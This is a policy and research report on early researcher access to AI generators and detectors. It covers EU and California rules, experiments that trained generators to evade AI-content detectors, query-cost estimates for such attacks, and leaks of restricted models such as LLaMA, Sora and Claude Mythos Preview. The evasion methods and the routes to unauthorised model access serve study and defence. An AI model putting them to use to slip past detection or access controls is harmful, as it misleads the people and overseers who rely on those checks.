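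Signatories must also provide a free detector for each kind of mark they use. Those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if the service is expensive to run. But every signatory must give free access, with no limit on requests, to listed groups, including independent researchers, media, fact-checkers, educational institutions, civil society organisations and regulators.

The code makes a temporary exception for text detectors. While they remain unreliable, a company may restrict them to verified experts with a legitimate need, but it must give independent researchers and the other listed groups access under suitable controls. This fits what Anthropic and OpenAI are doing. The code sets no deadline for answering applications and no appeal process for rejected researchers.

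Unlimited requests are valuable for research because measuring a false-positive rate of 0.1% takes many thousands of human texts, and repeating the test across languages and kinds of writing takes many more. But they would also help an evader who obtained a researcher's account. The code encourages rate limits to prevent attacks, which is hard to reconcile with unlimited requests for researchers. It also forbids companies from keeping copies of the texts people submit. That protects a journalist's unpublished documents, but makes it harder to notice that someone has submitted a thousand versions of the same paragraph.

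Companies can provide the detector by publishing a specification, distributing software or running an online service. For a text watermark with a secret key, distributing software is riskier than running an online service, because a skilled user might extract the key. An online service corresponds to the more closed of the six levels of access that Stray and colleagues describe.

A company that replaces its detector must make sure the new one still recognises older marks. If it stops offering its own detector altogether, for example because it closes down, it must hand the detector to the authorities.

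By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together in some way. At present a researcher who finds a suspicious text has to ask each company separately. The code suggests three solutions:

- A standard interface could send a query to the relevant detectors.
- A publicly readable "signpost" in the content could show which detector to use.
- Companies could build a shared detector that others can join.

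Companies may choose another method that works as well. Any of these should save researchers a lot of time, but none gives them access to a model before its release.

### Whether the law requires early access

Several parts of the European code do apply before release, but none of them obliges a company to let outside researchers in.

| Provision | Status | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| The company tests its marks and detector | Required | Before release and regularly afterwards |
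| Independent experts take part in the tests | Optional | No set time |
| A model's developer offers a detector for its output | Encouraged | Before the model goes on the market |
| Independent researchers get free use of the detector | Required | No early access required |

The third provision comes closest to early access, but it is meant to help companies that build products on someone else's model. These companies need a working detector before they can launch. A detection researcher might benefit if the developer made the detector public at that point, but the developer has no duty to do so. Authorities can ask for access to a company's marking and detection systems when their work requires it, but this doesn't extend to academics.

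The code also does little for researchers who build classifiers. It calls detection without a watermark "forensic detection", makes it optional and says such methods were not yet mature enough to meet the law's standards. It encourages companies to contribute to shared reference datasets but doesn't require them to supply samples from a new model, let alone token probabilities or weights. If someone has removed the watermark or the text comes from an unmarked model, researchers still have to rely on classifiers and probability tests, which can fail on text from a new generator.

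California's AI Transparency Act, known as SB 942, doesn't require developers to share a detection tool, a watermark key or a model with researchers before release either. It covers developers whose generators are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly visitors or users. They must offer a free public tool, also usable through an API, that shows whether their own system created or altered an image, a video or an audio recording. The law doesn't cover text. Developers may limit access to the tool in response to demonstrable security risks. The state legislature postponed these requirements from January to August 2026.

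### A working detector as a condition of release

In 2023, Knott and colleagues called for a law that would go further by making a reliable detector a condition of release. The public could use the detector to check whether the model had produced all or part of any item. They argued that this was technically feasible, and that detection would come to depend on the developer as generated content became harder to tell from human work.

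The European code adopts part of this idea. Signatories must test their detector before release, as Knott and colleagues wanted, but they don't have to convince an outsider first, and they can use their own internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Independent experts drafted the code in a process the Commission coordinated (Garina, 2026, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*). Dino Pedreschi, a co-author of the Knott paper, was vice-chair of the group that wrote the code's section for AI developers.

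OpenAI's history shows why a legal requirement might be necessary. By 2024 the company had an unreleased text watermark that it reportedly considered 99.9% effective given enough text. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector* reports that in an internal survey, nearly a third of ChatGPT users said a detector would put them off. A worldwide survey that OpenAI commissioned found four-to-one support for AI detection and transparency. A company that watermarks its text while its competitors don't may lose customers, even if most people want every company to do it. A rule that applies to every company removes that disadvantage. OpenAI introduced a text watermark once the EU required one, but turned it on by default only there.

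In the 2024 episode, an OpenAI spokesperson also warned that a detector could particularly affect non-native English speakers. A watermark test shouldn't mistake their own writing for AI text more often than anyone else's, because it doesn't judge style. But many of them use chatbots to correct or translate their work, and the mark cannot show that the ideas and first draft were theirs. With a public detector, any employer or teacher could wrongly conclude that the work was not their own. Restricting the detector to experts reduces this risk but gives up the openness that Knott and colleagues wanted.

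Regulators would also have to decide what counts as reliable. If a text detector had to catch 95% of marked passages after moderate editing, OpenAI's would fail by a wide margin, and the rule might keep every capable language model off the market. A standard that covered only long, unedited text would let developers pass with detectors that fail on much of what people publish. The European code calls for a high level of reliability as far as technically feasible but sets no number, which leaves companies plenty of room to decide that their own results are good enough.

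Such a rule is even harder to apply to open-weight models, because users could switch off the watermark after release even if the developer had demonstrated a perfect detector. Knott and colleagues also suggest a private log of everything the model generates, but this wouldn't work either, since developers can't see what people generate on their own computers. Enforcing the condition strictly would amount to banning the open release of capable generators, while loose enforcement would let people who want to evade detection use open models instead of watermarked ones.

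These objections count more against making release depend on a fixed detection rate than against outside testing. A law could instead require developers to let independent researchers test the detector before the model's release and publish the results, however poor. Schools and newsrooms would then know how far to trust the detector, and a weak result would not by itself block the model.

### Tests that don't need the secret key

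Researchers can study the SynthID-Text method using its open-source version, but they can only measure how strong the watermark is in a new model by testing that model's own output. The watermark is weaker in a model that more often has only one likely next token, so detection could get worse with a new release even if the developer changes neither the method nor the key.

For most such tests, researchers would need a monitored sampling interface and a detector API. They could generate texts in many languages and on many subjects, edit them, and count how many the detector still catches. To measure false positives, they could run the detector on human writing, without any access to the new model. Both tests would let them publish a fair assessment on release day, while the developer kept its weights and its key.

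Researchers who want to examine individual tokens or build a better detector need a key, but not necessarily the one the public model will use. The developer could mark early samples with a separate test key and share that key with them. If it leaked, nobody could use it to forge or remove the mark in the public model's text. Any general weakness researchers found in the method would still affect the public version, so the developer would need time to fix it before the researchers published the details.

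A short period of early access would be enough for much of this work, because the tests involve no retraining. OpenAI announced its watermark, published its own detection rates and opened applications for its detector at the same time, so outsiders could not check the figures beforehand. With a few weeks' access, several teams could have run the same edits on textGrain and SynthID-Text and reported the results at the same false-positive rate.

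## Experiments that train generators against detectors

Besides leaks, the main objection to early access is that someone could use a better detector to train a generator that evades it. A detector's scores show which outputs look most human, and training can make the generator produce more of them. With a complete copy of the detector, a trainer can also calculate which changes to the generator will lower the score. Generative adversarial networks such as StyleGAN3 learn in much the same way.

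### Who could train against a detector

To train a generator against a detector, an outsider needs a generator they can retrain, such as an open-weight model, and a detector they can download or query. When a developer gives researchers early samples, outsiders get neither. The risk begins when the researchers publish the detector they built with those samples or sell access to its scores.

A developer already has the generator, so it needs only the detector's verdicts to train the generator against the detector. It can get them if a detection partner shares the detector itself or returns scores for individual outputs. The developer must still decide to use the verdicts in training, but it may do so without wanting to deceive anyone, because customers want realism and a detector's score can serve as a measure of it.

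### How far detection fell

Four experiments trained models against detectors and measured the effect on detectors that had not been updated in response. *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against* (Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 2 to write text that detectors would score as human. One of those detectors was RoBERTa, which OpenAI had published in 2019 while acknowledging that evaders could use it. *StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) trained a separate model to rewrite finished text, using scores from RoBERTa and Fast-DetectGPT. *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (Cui, Salvi and colleagues, 2026) retrained the last stage of a speech generator. *RealGen* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used two image detectors to make images from the open-weight generator FLUX.1-dev more realistic.

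| What the researchers trained | Access to the detector | Result for a detector used in training | Result for a detector not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model (2024) | Scores | RoBERTa: AUC from 0.84 to 0.63 | Originality: AUC from 0.99 to 0.69 |
| Rewriting model (2026) | Scores | Fast-DetectGPT: detection rate from 38.8% to 0.2% | MAGE: detection rate from 84.3% to 8.9% |
| Speech generator (2026) | Complete copy | RawNet2: AUC from 0.97 to 0.65 | AASIST: AUC from 0.9995 to 0.87 |
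| Image generator (2025) | Scores | OmniAID: average "real" score from 21 to 38 out of 100 | Effort: average "real" score from 15 to 32 out of 100 |

The detection rates are at a 1% false-positive rate. Evasion carried over to other detectors in all four experiments, but not to every detector.

Among the commercial detectors that Nicks and colleagues tested, training against RoBERTa substantially lowered only Originality's AUC. Winston's AUC fell slightly, from 0.53 to 0.46, while those of GPTZero and Sapling rose a little. All three had been much weaker than Originality before training. In a separate test on creative writing, they trained a small chat model against Originality. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Originality detected 89% of the model's stories before training, 32% after one round and 23% after a second. These detectors date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence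 about current products, but an evader today would have everything the method requires.

Outsiders usually can't retrain a closed generator as they like, but they can still put its text through a separate rewriting model like Ranganath and Ramesh's. On average, the four detectors in their study caught 45.0% of the original text and 2.4% of the rewritten text. Ordinary paraphrasing, which didn't use detector scores, only lowered the average to 28.4%.

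MAGE's AUC fell only from 0.98 to 0.89, although its detection rate at the strict threshold fell by almost nine-tenths.

Evading detection lowered the quality of the text. An AI judge gave the rewritten passages 2.5 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.8 for ordinary paraphrases, and an automatic check suggested that the rewriting often changed the meaning. Quality fell less in the 2024 experiment, where human readers preferred the original model's text to the evasive version 61% of the time.

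Twenty expert listeners instead rated the retrained generator's speech as more realistic than before. Cui and colleagues suggest that detectors pick up small flaws that listeners also dislike, so removing them makes the speech both harder to detect and better to listen to. The study tested only one generator and did not test phone-line or other real-world conditions. Its detectors had already trained on speech from that generator, as early samples are supposed to allow, but a round of training the generator against one detector undid much of the benefit.

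The generated images also became more convincing. When GPT-5 was asked whether a generated picture or a real photograph looked more realistic, it picked the generated one 43% of the time, up from 13% before training. On average, the detectors in the table still scored the images closer to "fake" than to "real". Ye and colleagues report average scores, which can't be converted into detection rates.

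A developer of image or voice models therefore has a commercial reason to train against detectors even if it does not care about evading them. The incentive looks weaker for text.

### Developers that use detectors in training

At least one company, the Chinese technology firm Meituan, has trained a released model against a detector. It used a detector of AI-generated images as one of several rewards for LongCat-Image, whose weights anyone can download. According to the *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), the aim was to give images the texture of the physical world. Meituan did not depend on a detection partner, because it developed its own reward models and a separate in-house detector to remove AI-generated pictures from the training data.

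*Z-Image* (2025) describes another image generator trained with rewards for aesthetic quality, following instructions, and "AI-Content Detection perception". The last phrase may refer to a detector's score or to how artificial an image looks to people.

*REALIS* (2026), a collection of images for testing detectors, found that most detectors struggled with Z-Image-Turbo, the fast version of that model, and with Kandinsky 5. Images from Imagen 4 Ultra and a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 were relatively easy to detect. Training against a detector could explain why Z-Image-Turbo's images were harder to detect, but the generators differ in many other ways, so the reward may have had little effect.

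### Retraining the detector in turn

Defenders can steer a generator in the same way and retrain the detector on the images it misjudged. *Where Detectors Fail* did this with an already strong detector and raised its average accuracy from 87.4% to 93.9%. In *SPARED*, Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026) alternated between training an image editor to fool a detector and training the detector to catch the editor's fakes. The detector improved with every round on three outside test sets.

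Text detectors can also recover. In *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026), a detector trained only on ordinary GPT-4o text was right 77% of the time on text altered to mislead it. Training on altered text raised this to 95% without reducing its accuracy on ordinary text. It was less accurate on altered text from GPT-5.1, which it had not trained on.

So retraining works, at least against known forms of evasion. But these studies don show whether an updated detector still works once a new generator is trained to evade it. The two image studies measured progress on standard test sets, not against such a generator. Nicks and colleagues expected any new detector to fail once someone trained against it, so they advised people to stop relying on text detectors. They did not test retrained detectors, so their conclusion goes further than their evidence. Defenders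 do have a practical disadvantage, though, because they need examples of the evasive output and an evader has no reason to supply them.

The evidence suggests that this reply weakens the case for giving researchers early access to weights. They could use that access to attack their own detectors before release, but they can do most of this work with generators that are already public. In *Where Detectors Fail*, the weaker detector reached 78.1% after training with Stable Diffusion 1.4, 76.2% with the much newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and 80.2% with three generators combined.

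### Private detectors and yes-or-no answers

Keeping a detector private makes it harder to train against, but selling access to its scores removes much of that protection. Nicks and colleagues found that 10,000 queries were enough to weaken a strong detector and usually cost less than $150 at the commercial services they studied. Honest customers with many documents to check might easily send that many.

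Yes-or-no answers slow this kind of training. The 2024 method compares two outputs and rewards the one with the more human score, so a pair with the same verdict provides no training signal. Suppose a detector flags 90% of a generator's outputs. If the verdicts are independent, only 18% of pairs contain one flagged and one unflagged output (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). To collect 5,000 useful pairs, the evader would need about 56,000 queries instead of 10,000, which would still cost less than about $850 at those prices. If the detector flags 99%, the evader would need about 505,000 queries and might pay up to $7,600. Yes-or-no answers therefore protect a detector best when it already catches nearly everything, and they protect it less as the generator gets better at evading it. They also prevent honest users from seeing how confident the detector is.

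Evaders can reduce the accuracy of a detector that outsiders cannot query by training against a public one. Originality, MAGE and AASIST all lost accuracy even though they were not used in training. AASIST held up much better than the detector Cui and colleagues trained against, so secrecy did help there, but it would have made little difference for MAGE.

### Combining detectors

Combining detectors helps only if they fail on different items. *RAID* (2025), an image benchmark unrelated to the text benchmark of the same name, altered finished images to fool one detector and then tested them on six others. Detectors built on similar foundations tended to fail on the same images. Fakes altered to fool one CLIP-based detector also fooled the other CLIP-based detectors at least 77.6% of the time.

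*MASH* (2026) found that text generators trained to evade classifiers also evaded Binoculars, a statistical test that compares two language models' predictions. But generators trained to evade Binoculars did not evade the classifiers. Adding a classifier to a statistical test should therefore make evasion harder, while adding the test to a classifier may make little difference.

Evaders can also train against several detectors at once. When Cui and colleagues used two instead of one, the AUC of AASIST, which they had not trained against, fell only slightly further, from 0.87 to 0.85. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who keeps a dissimilar detector in reserve, although each detector added to a combination tends to add false positives.

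### Quality gains without a detector

Some people reply that training against detectors hardly matters, because generators lose their detectable traces anyway as they improve. *Where Detectors Fail* provides some support for this. It compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version fine-tuned on high-quality pictures to look more photographic. Most detectors did much worse on the fine-tuned version, although nobody had trained it to evade them.

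But an image that looks better doesn't necessarily become undetectable. In the RealGen experiment, the average "real" score that GPT-5 gave single images rose from 43 to 93 out of 100, whereas Effort's reached only 32. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) describes a detector that never trains on generated images and instead uses what general image models have already learned about the difference between genuine and AI-generated pictures. Its mean AUC was 0.982 across 24 test sets, which included images from the latest generators. That average doesn't show how many fakes the detector catches at a low false-positive rate, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the traces are disappearing. Better image quality seems to defeat particular detectors more than detection in general, so training directly against detectors remains a separate danger.

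### A contract that bars training on scores

A contract could bar the developer from using a partner's scores, or anything derived from them, to train or select its models. No experiment tests such a promise, and an outsider would struggle to prove a breach. The promise would be needed under terms like those published for GPT-2's partners, which required regular reports to OpenAI, because a detection team's report would naturally describe which texts its detector had missed.

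As Meituan's example shows, such a clause can't stop a developer from building or downloading its own detector and using the score as a reward. The carry-over in the experiments suggests that this could also weaken its partners' detectors. The clause would still stop the developer from training directly against a partner's detector, which usually does the most damage. The partner can make the clause easier to keep by reporting only totals.

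A total such as "the detector caught 92% of 5,000 clips" shows the public how well detection works but not which clips escaped, so it is of very little use for training a generator to evade the detector. A developer could still misuse totals by getting them for many versions of a model and releasing the one with the lowest detection rate. Testing only the final version would prevent that.

### Sharing generators, detectors and results

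The objection hardly applies to sharing generators with researchers. Leaked weights would give outsiders another model to retrain, but they can already retrain many open-weight models.

These experiments provide the strongest case against publishing detectors, or selling precise scores to anyone who pays, whether or not the researchers had early access. Early access can make the timing worse. If a team publishes a detector adapted to a new open-weight generator on release day, outsiders can immediately start training the generator against it. The team could instead publish its error rates and give vetted users a limited number of queries, but this would make its work harder for other researchers to check.

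Sending results back to the developer falls in between. The developer can use scores for individual outputs directly as a training reward, and doing so would probably improve an image or voice product. An early-access agreement can avoid most of that risk by having researchers withhold the individual scores and give the developer only the totals they publish.

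## Restricted releases that leaked: LLaMA, Sora and Claude Mythos Preview

The other main objection to early access is that the model will leak. Three AI developers have lost control of a model they had shared with only a limited group. Meta lost the weights of a language model. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their weights but found people outside the group using models on their servers.

| Model | What early users had | How outsiders got it | Could the developer undo the leak? |
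|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | A copy of the weights | Someone posted a download link | No |
| Sora, 2024 | Access to a hosted model | Testers shared their access on a public web page | Yes, within about three hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Access to a hosted model | A contractor's access and a guessed web address | Yes, but outsiders had it for at least two weeks |

### LLaMA's weights

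In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a language model with up to 65 billion parameters. It wanted outside researchers to study problems such as bias and false information, and let them download the weights if it approved their application. CyberScoop reported that Meta decided case by case. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a download link on the anonymous message board 4chan. Someone also asked Meta to add the link to LLaMA's official GitHub page. Copies spread through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network that has no central server to shut down because users download from each other.

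Any approved researcher, or anyone who got into a researcher's computer, could have leaked the files. A developer can make tiny changes to each recipient's copy, but these would only let it trace a leak to a recipient.

In a US Senate (2023) letter that June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta how many researchers it had approved and how it had vetted them. They also asked whether it had considered providing access through an API or its own restricted computing environment instead of handing over the weights. They thought Meta should have expected the leak, but accepted that having the full model allows research that is hard to do on closed systems. Detection researchers face the same trade-off, since some of their methods also require running or altering the generator.

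The two senators were especially worried that LLaMA had few safeguards. When asked to write a message from someone posing as a person's son who needs money, LLaMA complied, while ChatGPT refused. Meta could train later models to refuse, but it couldn't change the copies already on other people's computers. By June, people had used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations on the app, the kind of text detectors are supposed to catch.

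The leak also let any detection researcher get a copy without Meta's approval. Meta soon loosened its restrictions, and in July 2023 it released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

### Sora's testers

OpenAI first showed Sora, which makes video clips from written prompts, in February 2024. It then let some artists, designers and filmmakers try the model and give feedback. On 26 November, a group of these testers made their access public to protest what they considered exploitation (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*).

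The Sora testers shared their access to the model, since they did not have its weights. Digital Trends reported that they used their authentication tokens, the codes that identify approved users to OpenAI's servers, to run a public page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anyone could generate a video by typing a prompt into the page. It stayed up for about three hours before Hugging Face or OpenAI cut it off. By then, several people had posted clips on social media that OpenAI could not recall.

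OpenAI apparently blocked all the early testers, not just the protesters, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). If detection researchers had been in the same programme, they might have lost access mid-experiment because of other people's actions.

Vetting would probably not have prevented this leak, because the testers were the kind of people OpenAI had meant to invite. They objected to the terms, and more than 600 artists signed an open letter complaining of unpaid work, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI’s Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists* (2024). OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary and that testers only had to use Sora responsibly and not share confidential details. Detection researchers could resent similar terms, particularly if they work unpaid and need the company's approval to publish, as GPT-2's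 partners did. Fair terms may reduce the risk of a leak as well as attract better researchers.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, on 7 April 2026. The company considered it too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to everyone. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model first to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

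Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Over 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic puts the initial total at roughly 50. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Partners used a hosted model through Anthropic's API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

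Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after one month the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Mozilla's figure is the best evidence that the head start made software safer, because it counts flaws that were fixed. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed in total.

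Anthropic separately used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 findings the model had rated as serious. They confirmed that 90.6% were real flaws and 62.4% were serious. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

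Fixes were still rare in November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public record of these flaws. That is about 4% of the roughly 5,100 distinct flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers and not withdrawn. It is less than 1% of the 37,966 findings Anthropic had announced, but nobody had checked most of those. The true number is probably higher, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. The record also appears to leave out the partners' own software.

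Many reports also wasted maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports and examined 34 of them. Nineteen did not describe vulnerabilities, and he confirmed six others as low severity. Poireault connects such cases to Anthropic's decision to send unverified findings in bulk to maintainers who asked for them.

Glasswing found flaws much faster than people could check and fix them. Detection researchers would have a similar problem, because checking and deploying a detector can take much longer than retraining it. For early access to work, a developer has to allow time for checking and deployment, or help pay for them.

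### Who got Mythos Preview and who didn't

Anthropic chose the partners and has not published a complete list. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reportedly had no access two weeks after the launch. The National Security Agency was already using the model, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*. The White House was working on giving other agencies a version.

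In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. That gives a rough principle for choosing partners, which the voice detection deals lack. A developer could similarly prioritise detection teams whose tools reach the most people, although this would favour large companies over university groups.

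### How outsiders got in

A small group in a private Discord chat began using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg broke the story two weeks later, and *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises its findings. One member's job at an Anthropic contractor gave the group part of the access it needed. The group then guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's past practices, which it knew from information that hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

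The group still had access when Bloomberg reported on it. It had reportedly been using the model to build simple websites, not to carry out attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment (computer systems run by an outside supplier) and had no evidence that the incident affected its own systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* blames reliance on vendor environments instead of technical controls.

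David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen". He thought thousands of people probably had access across the partner companies, and that every addition made a leak more likely. His worry is reasonable for large programmes, but it doesn't fit the reported facts of this case very well. The group got in through one of Anthropic's suppliers, not a Glasswing partner. One member also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models, which Glasswing's partners had no part in. If that is true, Anthropic might have had the same leak without giving any defender early access.

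Lindner also assumed that China must already have the model if a random chat group could get it. There is no public evidence that China has it, but the leak makes this harder to rule out. The Discord group's access became known because its members talked to a journalist, which a spy agency would not have done.

### Leaked access and leaked weights

A developer can shut off a hosted model, and Anthropic soon did so on a much larger scale. On 12 June, the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Hundreds of millions of people lost access to Fable 5, whether or not they had done anything wrong. Anthropic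 had restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July (Bove, 2026).

Meta had no such option with LLaMA. People who have the weights can run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot see their prompts, suspend their accounts or add a safeguard. They can also fine-tune it, which often removes its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

Cutting off access to a model does not undo everything users did with it. If the Discord group had used Mythos Preview to find flaws in a bank's software, it would still know about them. Someone with access to a hosted model can also save its outputs and train an imitation on them, a practice called distillation. The damage depends on how long the access lasts and how many requests the developer allows. Visitors to the Sora page could make some short videos in three hours, while a determined group could have collected a large training set from Mythos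 Preview in two weeks unless limits or monitoring stopped it.

OpenAI found out about the Sora leak almost at once because the testers publicised it, whereas the Discord group kept its access private and held on to it much longer. Logs and expiring accounts, which Charnock and colleagues recommend for safety testers, would help a detection programme deal with leaks that are kept private. A developer could also give each research team its own login and query limit, and investigate when one team's use suddenly changes.

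### How long Glasswing's head start lasted

The public got some access to comparable models within about two months, but usually with safeguards that Glasswing's partners did not face. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how well several of these models can attack computer networks. Its best-known test is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

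| Model | When the public could use it | Comparison with the restricted models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | By 12 June at the latest | Completed the simulated attack in 3 of 10 tries, compared with 6 of 10 for a later version of Mythos Preview |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June, 63 days after Glasswing began | Same underlying model as Mythos 5, but a weaker model answers risky requests |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 16 July, 100 days after Glasswing began | Completed the simulated attack in 1 of 10 tries |

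GPT-5.5 came closest in the shortest time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the results for it and Mythos Preview, but ten tries each are too few to measure the gap precisely. The later version of Mythos Preview did, however, also complete a second simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 tries. AISI dates both models' jump in ability to April 2026, and in June Anthropic described GPT-5.5 as widely available. So the partners' lead over users of the best public model may have lasted only weeks.

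Fable 5 shows that a release date can be misleading. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the model automatically passes certain security, biology and chemistry requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Glasswing's partners got Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. The public could use the new model for most work after 63 days, but defenders kept their advantage in finding and exploiting flaws for as long as the safeguards held. The 150 organisations that Anthropic added on 2 June had at most a week before Fable 5 came out, so they depended on this advantage much more than the first 50 did.

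Attackers who want no safeguards can use open-weight models. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the leading ones were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If that gap had held, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. But AISI warned that its estimate did not show whether open models would repeat the latest jump.

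Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to publish the weights by 27 July, had not repeated it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US government's testing centre, found that it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. In another test, on 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average. Glasswing's partners therefore stayed ahead of open-weight models for more than three months, even though the public already had Fable 5.

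A head start in detection would end more abruptly than one in security, because a developer can release a model while restricting its most dangerous security capabilities, but it can't release an image generator without letting people make images. A detection team therefore has to finish its work before the release and gains little from a release that withholds some functions.

### The chance of a leak

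The risk grows quickly with the number of recipients if each one might leak independently of the others. If each of n recipients has a probability p of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1%, the chance of a leak is 1% for one recipient and about 40% for fifty, because all fifty keep the model safe only 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, of the time. The table gives this chance for GPT-2's four partners, Glasswing's first 50 and the roughly 200 organisations after the June expansion.

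| Chance that one recipient leaks | 4 recipients | 50 recipients | 200 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 4% | 40% | 87% |
| 5% | 19% | 92% | Over 99.9% |

Nobody knows which row is realistic. LLaMA, Sora and Mythos Preview are famous partly because they leaked, so we cannot use them to estimate how often restricted releases stay secure. GPT-2's four partners provide little evidence either, because even if each had had a 10% chance of leaking the model, there was about a two in three chance that none of them would. Microsoft has investigated a suspected leak from its much larger programme for security companies, but those companies receive information about software flaws, not a model.

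The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Suppose all 50 recipients use the same login system, and the 1% risk comes entirely from a flaw in it. Then either everyone's access leaks or nobody's does, and the total risk is 1% instead of 40%. More generally, when recipients share weaknesses, leaks tend to happen together. For a given risk per recipient, this lowers the chance of at least one leak. But a leak may be harder to contain, because the developer can't fix it by suspending one account.

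The Mythos case suggests that a developer's own suppliers can leak a model, but the formula gives a programme with no recipients zero risk. Suppose the suppliers have a 10% chance of leaking the model, and the developer then adds five detection teams with a 1% chance each. The total risk rises from 10% to about 14%. Halving the risk from suppliers would reduce the total more than turning away all five teams.

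Counting organisations is also misleading, because individuals leak models and a bank may give access to many more people than a university laboratory does. If each person with access had a one in 5,000 chance of leaking, fifty companies with 40 users each would have a 33% chance of at least one leak, compared with 3% for fifty laboratories with three users each. A developer could therefore include many small detection teams at little extra risk if they protect their accounts as well as large companies do, but some won't, because a small laboratory may have no security staff.

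Recipients can also influence each other. Sora's testers acted together over a shared complaint, so the chance that one of them would leak depended heavily on how the others felt. Assessing each tester's risk separately would miss this, and poor terms can raise the risk from every recipient at once.

The risk of a leak also depends on how long access lasts. If the 1% risk is per month, 50 recipients have a 63% chance of at least one leak over two months but only about 12% over one week. Shortening the head start may therefore reduce the risk as much as cutting the number of recipients. This is a reason to favour detection researchers who can finish quickly, such as teams that already have a tested detector and only need to retrain it on new images.

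### Why the cost depends on the release plan

If a developer is about to publish a model's weights, a leak only makes them public sooner. Kimi K3's developer opened the hosted model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. If it had given detection researchers the weights on the first day and one researcher had leaked them on 20 July, they would have become public at most seven days early.

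Early access can still be worthwhile if the weights leak. Suppose a team needs 14 days to update its detector and gets the weights 60 days before release. Without early access, people could use the new model for 14 days before the updated detector was ready. A leak on day 5 would shorten that gap to nine days, and by day 20 the detector would already be finished. Only a leak on the first day would leave the full 14-day gap. For detection, then, a leak can cancel the benefit but does not make the gap longer than it would have been without early access.

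This argument is limited because a leak also brings forward harms that detectors do nothing about, such as malware, and may catch schools and newsrooms unprepared because nobody has announced a new model. It also assumes that the leaked copy is the same as the public one. If the developer later adds safety training or a watermark to the weights, people with the early copy can keep using it without them. A developer should therefore share the version it intends to publish, even if finishing that version leaves researchers less time.

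When a developer plans to offer a model only as a hosted service, the harm from a leak depends on what leaks. Sora's testers opened their access 13 days before OpenAI released the product on 9 December 2024. OpenAI lost a little secrecy and perhaps some goodwill, but it kept the weights and could still decide who used Sora.

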